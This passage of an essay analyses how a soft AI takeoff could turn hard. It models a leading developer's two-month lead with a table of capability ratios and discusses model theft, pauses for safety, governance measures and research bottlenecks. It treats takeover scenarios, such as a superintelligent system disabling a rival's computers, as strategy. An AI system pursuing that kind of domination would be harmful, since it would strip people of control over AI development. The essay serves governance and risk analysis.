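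If the effects outside the laboratory were slow, being first would bring less immediate reward, because new weapons would still have to wait for factories. But digital attacks would not have to wait. A laboratory can find a weakness in a day, and defences can take a long time to install because everyone else has to replace the software that contains it. thezvi's *AI #197* reports that in early December, following recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, American security agencies and eight large technology companies called for a rapid change to encryption that quantum computers cannot break.

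Secrecy might also keep governments from knowing who the first developer was. They could supervise the company with the best public model and overlook a competitor with a better private one.

### Three developers and one short phase

When a soft takeoff turns hard, people already know which few companies could develop AGI first, because they have seen during the gradual years which ones can build leading systems. The order in which those companies finish may still depend on differences of a few months.

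Suppose developer B is two months behind developer A, and C is four months behind A. The capability of each developer's AI doubles every four months until AI does most of the research. The final phase then begins, and capability doubles ten times at a steady rate, reaching about a thousand times its level at the start of the phase. No developer steals from, shares with or interferes with another. The table describes the moment when A finishes the final phase.

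| Length of final phase | B's position | C's position | A's system compared with B's | A's system compared with C's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | starts in 1 month | starts in 3 months | 1,200 times as good | 1,700 times as good |
| 3 months | 1 month in | starts in 1 month | 100 times | 1,200 times |
| 6 months | 4 months in | 2 months in | 10 times | 100 times |
| 12 months | 10 months in | 8 months in | 3.2 times | 10 times |
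| 24 months | 22 months in | 20 months in | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |

B finishes two months after A in every row, so A is the only one with superintelligence for two months. A shorter final phase makes A's superiority during that time far greater, but does not extend it. Whether that is enough depends on what A can do in two months. A could perhaps disable B's computers, but could hardly build an army.

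B and C might also resist. Rice guesses that this is why Christiano doubts that one developer would dominate: runners-up with almost equally capable AI can defend themselves fairly well, and they soon reach the level the leader had. This argument is convincing if the final phase lasts a year or two. If it lasts three months, B would have to hold out for two months against a system a hundred times as good as its own. B would still be much better prepared than today's world would be if a self-improving AI suddenly appeared, because B would have strong AI for defence and years of experience.

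A's lead also limits how long A can pause to make its system safe. With a two-month lead, A can extend a one-month final phase to three months and still finish level with B, but it can extend a year-long phase by only a sixth. The lead therefore allows proportionally more caution when progress is faster, provided A is willing to give up its whole advantage.

Theft could remove that choice. Suppose the phase lasts three months and C steals A's model a month before the end. If C can only run the stolen model, it will be about ten times behind when A finishes, instead of 1,200 times. If C can also continue the research, the two will be nearly level. Christiano particularly worries about this case, because a developer that paused after seeing signs of danger would know that a thief could continue the work. thezvi agrees that theft could matter a lot, but thinks people worry far too much about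 rivals catching up on their own, even if the leading laboratories paused for a substantial period.

The table treats the order as certain, but it would not be. Suppose luck shifts the date each developer starts its final phase, independently and with a standard deviation of three months. A then starts first 61 per cent of the time, B 28 per cent and C 11 per cent. A government that supervised only the apparent leader would miss the company that starts first in about two cases out of five.

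### What the gradual years allow

Governments don't have to guess which company will win if they apply the same rules to all of them. Three companies are few enough for inspectors to visit regularly, and governments can set up audits, security standards and treaties while the leaders are still close in capability. Each company has more reason to accept limits at that stage, because none knows that it will be first.

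The third Hinton Lecture was about such measures, including transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management they would need to stop later, when stopping matters most. He argued in the interview with Patel that laboratories should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. In the three-developer example, improving security during the last month would be too late if the thief already had access.

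Some of this had begun by December. thezvi reports that Amodei had published a second essay on pacing the frontier, with five elements he wants in AI legislation, and that OpenAI had agreed to at least some form of outside evaluators within the company. OpenAI also published the perplexity of its base models over time, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and proposed it as a way to track progress. Companies could use it to compare their pace without revealing their methods. But it gives little indication of how much of the research AI is doing, and a company could leave out its newest model.

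### A blurred threshold, close followers and slow experiments

According to thezvi, nobody will be able to say exactly when recursive self-improvement starts, but it is still useful to speak of a point after which people are increasingly out of the loop and progress keeps accelerating. In *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes for himself, distinguishes weak from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input into its own production, as AI has long been. Ball fears that a general alarm about recursion will lead to bans on useful work, but he does want laws to keep people in practical control of AI development.

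A blurred threshold makes a soft-then-hard takeoff harder to govern, but no less likely, since the model at the start of this section has no threshold. If a rule applies when AI does "most" of the research, developers can dispute what counts, and each has an interest in counting low. A blurred threshold can also make it unclear who is first, because one company might be the first to automate 90 per cent of its research and another the first to reach 95.

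Followers might also enter the final phase at almost the same time as the leader. If B were only half a month behind A and the phase lasted three months, A's system would be about three times as good as B's when A finished, much as in the twelve-month row of the table. Publication, staff moves or theft during the gradual years could bring developers that close. Several might then each have a chance to dominate, at slightly different times, but not take it because none could be sure that an attack would work. That would protect the balance of power, but no developer could then pause for safety, even briefly, without falling dangerously behind.

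The most serious objection is that bottlenecks could keep the last stage slow. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raises it in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He describes a software explosion as roughly ten years of progress in six months, with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data that AI did not produce. He puts the chance of one within three years at 10 to 20 per cent, because he finds the evidence insufficient. Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. He thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and expects a large acceleration to follow.

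Ten years of progress in six months means that research moves, on average, 20 times as fast as before. In the simple model, AI can achieve this only if the work it cannot speed up, including time spent waiting for experiments, makes up no more than 5 per cent of the original total. If that share is 20 per cent, research can never go more than five times as fast, and ten years of progress takes at least two years.

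Nobody outside the laboratories has good data on which figure is closer. METR saw no serious obstacle to further acceleration within a year, but thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks behind that judgement. Hyperdimensional reports that some sceptics attribute Anthropic's gains to spending on computing power, which has grown even faster than capability. METR disagrees about the cause. If the sceptics are right, progress would slow once a developer had to rely on the chips it already owned, and the final phase would go only as fast as new chips arrived. If that phase took two years, A's system would never be much more than twice as good as B's, and A's two-month lead would matter about as much as a lead in a soft takeoff.
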